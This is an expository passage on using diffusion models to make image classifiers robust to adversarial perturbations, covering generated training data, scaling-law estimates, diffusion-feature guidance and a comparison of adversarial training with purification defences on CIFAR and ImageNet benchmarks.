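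Real networks show a related problem called robust overfitting. As adversarial training continues, the training loss keeps falling but robust accuracy on new images gets worse. Extra training images make it harder for the network to memorise its training set, and a diffusion model can generate millions of them.

If the diffusion model takes a class as input, the requested class serves as the label. If it does not, a separate classifier has to label the images. Training usually mixes generated and real images and attacks both. A common choice of loss is TRADES, which for each image is

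cross-entropy on x + β · [largest divergence between the predictions for x and x + δ]

where δ ranges over the permitted perturbations and β, often 5, sets the importance of stable predictions relative to clean accuracy.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results that Huang and colleagues compiled in 2026, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
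|---|---|---|
| None | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million, much larger network | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Some of the improvement comes from longer training and, in the last row, a larger network. Image quality also matters. In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues used generated images to train a network that reached about 64%. Two years later, Zekai Wang and colleagues set the 70.69% record with the same kind of network, a better diffusion model and far more images. Their diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10, so the gain required no additional real photographs.

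### How far more data can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how much further this approach could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, using seven generators of different quality. They measured quality by FID, which compares statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. They then fitted the formula

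loss = A/N^a + B(1 + FID)^b/D^c + E(1 + FID)^e

where N is the number of weights, D the number of images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last is the loss that remains however large they become, and better images reduce it.

Bartoldson and colleagues used a separate fit to estimate how best to divide computation between network size and dataset size. With good images, ten times as much computation is best spent on a network about 3.6 times as large and a dataset about 2.7 times as large. With the worst images, more data is less useful, and the best factors are about 5.4 for the network and 1.9 for the dataset. Using such estimates, they matched the previous record with 20% less training computation. With more computation and 300 million generated images, they reached 74% robust accuracy, three points above the previous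 record.

Even with unlimited perfect images, predicted robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take an estimated 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for the best network in the study. This estimate extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion from one family of networks and one training method, so a better architecture or algorithm could change it considerably.

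The researchers also tested people on the images that fooled their best network, and estimated from this small study that people would correctly label about 90% of attacked images. The attack had changed the rest so much that the original label no longer fitted, so that a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. These are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because a person's judgement changes too. If a tenth of attacked images are like this, a perfect classifier would also score about 90%, and the network's 74% is about 82% of that maximum. The human estimate matches the predicted plateau, which is suggestive, but both figures are rough.

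### Borrowing a diffusion model's features

A diffusion model's internal activations may also be useful as features for a classifier. Predicting noise well requires recognising the content of noisy images, so these features might be less sensitive to small changes in the input.

Huang and colleagues used these features to guide adversarial training. For each training image, a frozen diffusion model computes features from a slightly noisy copy of the clean image. The classifier receives the adversarial version, and a small extra network translates its features into the diffusion model's format. The training loss is

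adversarial training loss − λ · (cosine similarity of the two sets of features)

with λ = 1.2. After training, they discard both the diffusion model and the extra network. The table shows the effect when training also uses generated images, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Clean, without guidance | Clean, with guidance | Robust, without guidance | Robust, with guidance |
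|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 94.35% | 95.13% | 71.31% | 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 68.53% | 69.95% | 36.52% | 37.43% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 74.67% | 76.86% | 54.88% | 55.53% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt | 74.40% | 76.30% | 54.34% | 56.42% |

Guidance gives consistent but small gains in robust accuracy. The gains are larger without generated images. In that setting, guidance raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.6% to 89.2% and robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7%.

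The benefit seems to come from generative training and not just from noisy inputs. Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion features with features from the same kind of network trained to classify noisy images. Robust accuracy in their CIFAR-10 test was then 62.6%, compared with 63.4% without any guide and 64.1% with diffusion features. Training collapsed when they used features from CLIP or either of two other widely used image models.

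*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* had already tested a method that needs less compute, which trains only a small classifier on frozen diffusion features and uses no adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, its most robust version scored 73% on clean images and 56% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, one version scored 61.9% on clean images and 46.3% under ten steps of PGD.

These robustness figures are unreliable. The 56% is higher than the 44.4% accuracy that the same classifier kept under one of AutoAttack's component attacks alone, which should be impossible. Random noise in the classifier is a likely reason. Ten-step PGD is also a weak test of these models. For one CIFAR-10 version, accuracy fell from 77.4% after ten steps to 49.2% after twenty. The sharp drop in Huang and colleagues' re-test of a similar version is consistent with these problems.

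### Purification or robust training?

The choice between adversarial training and purification depends largely on which attacks one expects. *ADBM* compared the two on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack against the adversarially trained network and PGD averaged over random draws against the purifiers.

| Defence | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L1, 12 | L2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with 50 million generated images | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
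| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

The adversarially trained network had trained only on L∞ perturbations, and it is far ahead against those but far behind against the other two. The same happened with 100 ImageNet classes, where the best adversarially trained network kept 50.3% accuracy under L∞ attacks and ADBM kept 25.2%. Under L2 attacks of length 2, the network kept 23.8% and ADBM 61.3%. Randomness may account for part of the purifiers' advantage. Liu and Wei's tests with fixed random draws don't rule this out, because they used L∞ attacks. Guidance from diffusion features improves robustness to unfamiliar attacks only modestly. For ConvNeXt on ImageNet, it raised accuracy under L2 attacks of length 2 from 43.5% to 47.6%.

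Purification also makes classification slower. On an Nvidia 3090 graphics card, the original DiffPure takes about 4.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. ADBM takes 0.25 seconds with five denoising steps and 0.06 seconds with one. Using one step instead of five lowers its average robust accuracy by less than a percentage point. An adversarially trained network takes about 0.01 seconds, whether or not its training used generated images or diffusion features, because it doesn't run the diffusion model when classifying. Its extra computation happens during training.

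Purifiers are harder to attack than adversarially trained networks when the attacker can only submit images and observe the outputs, even with L∞ perturbations. Under Square Attack at 8/255, ADBM kept 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.3% for the adversarially trained network. A purifier's randomness makes it difficult for the attacker to tell which changes help. The attacker could submit each candidate several times and average the outputs, but this would require many more queries.
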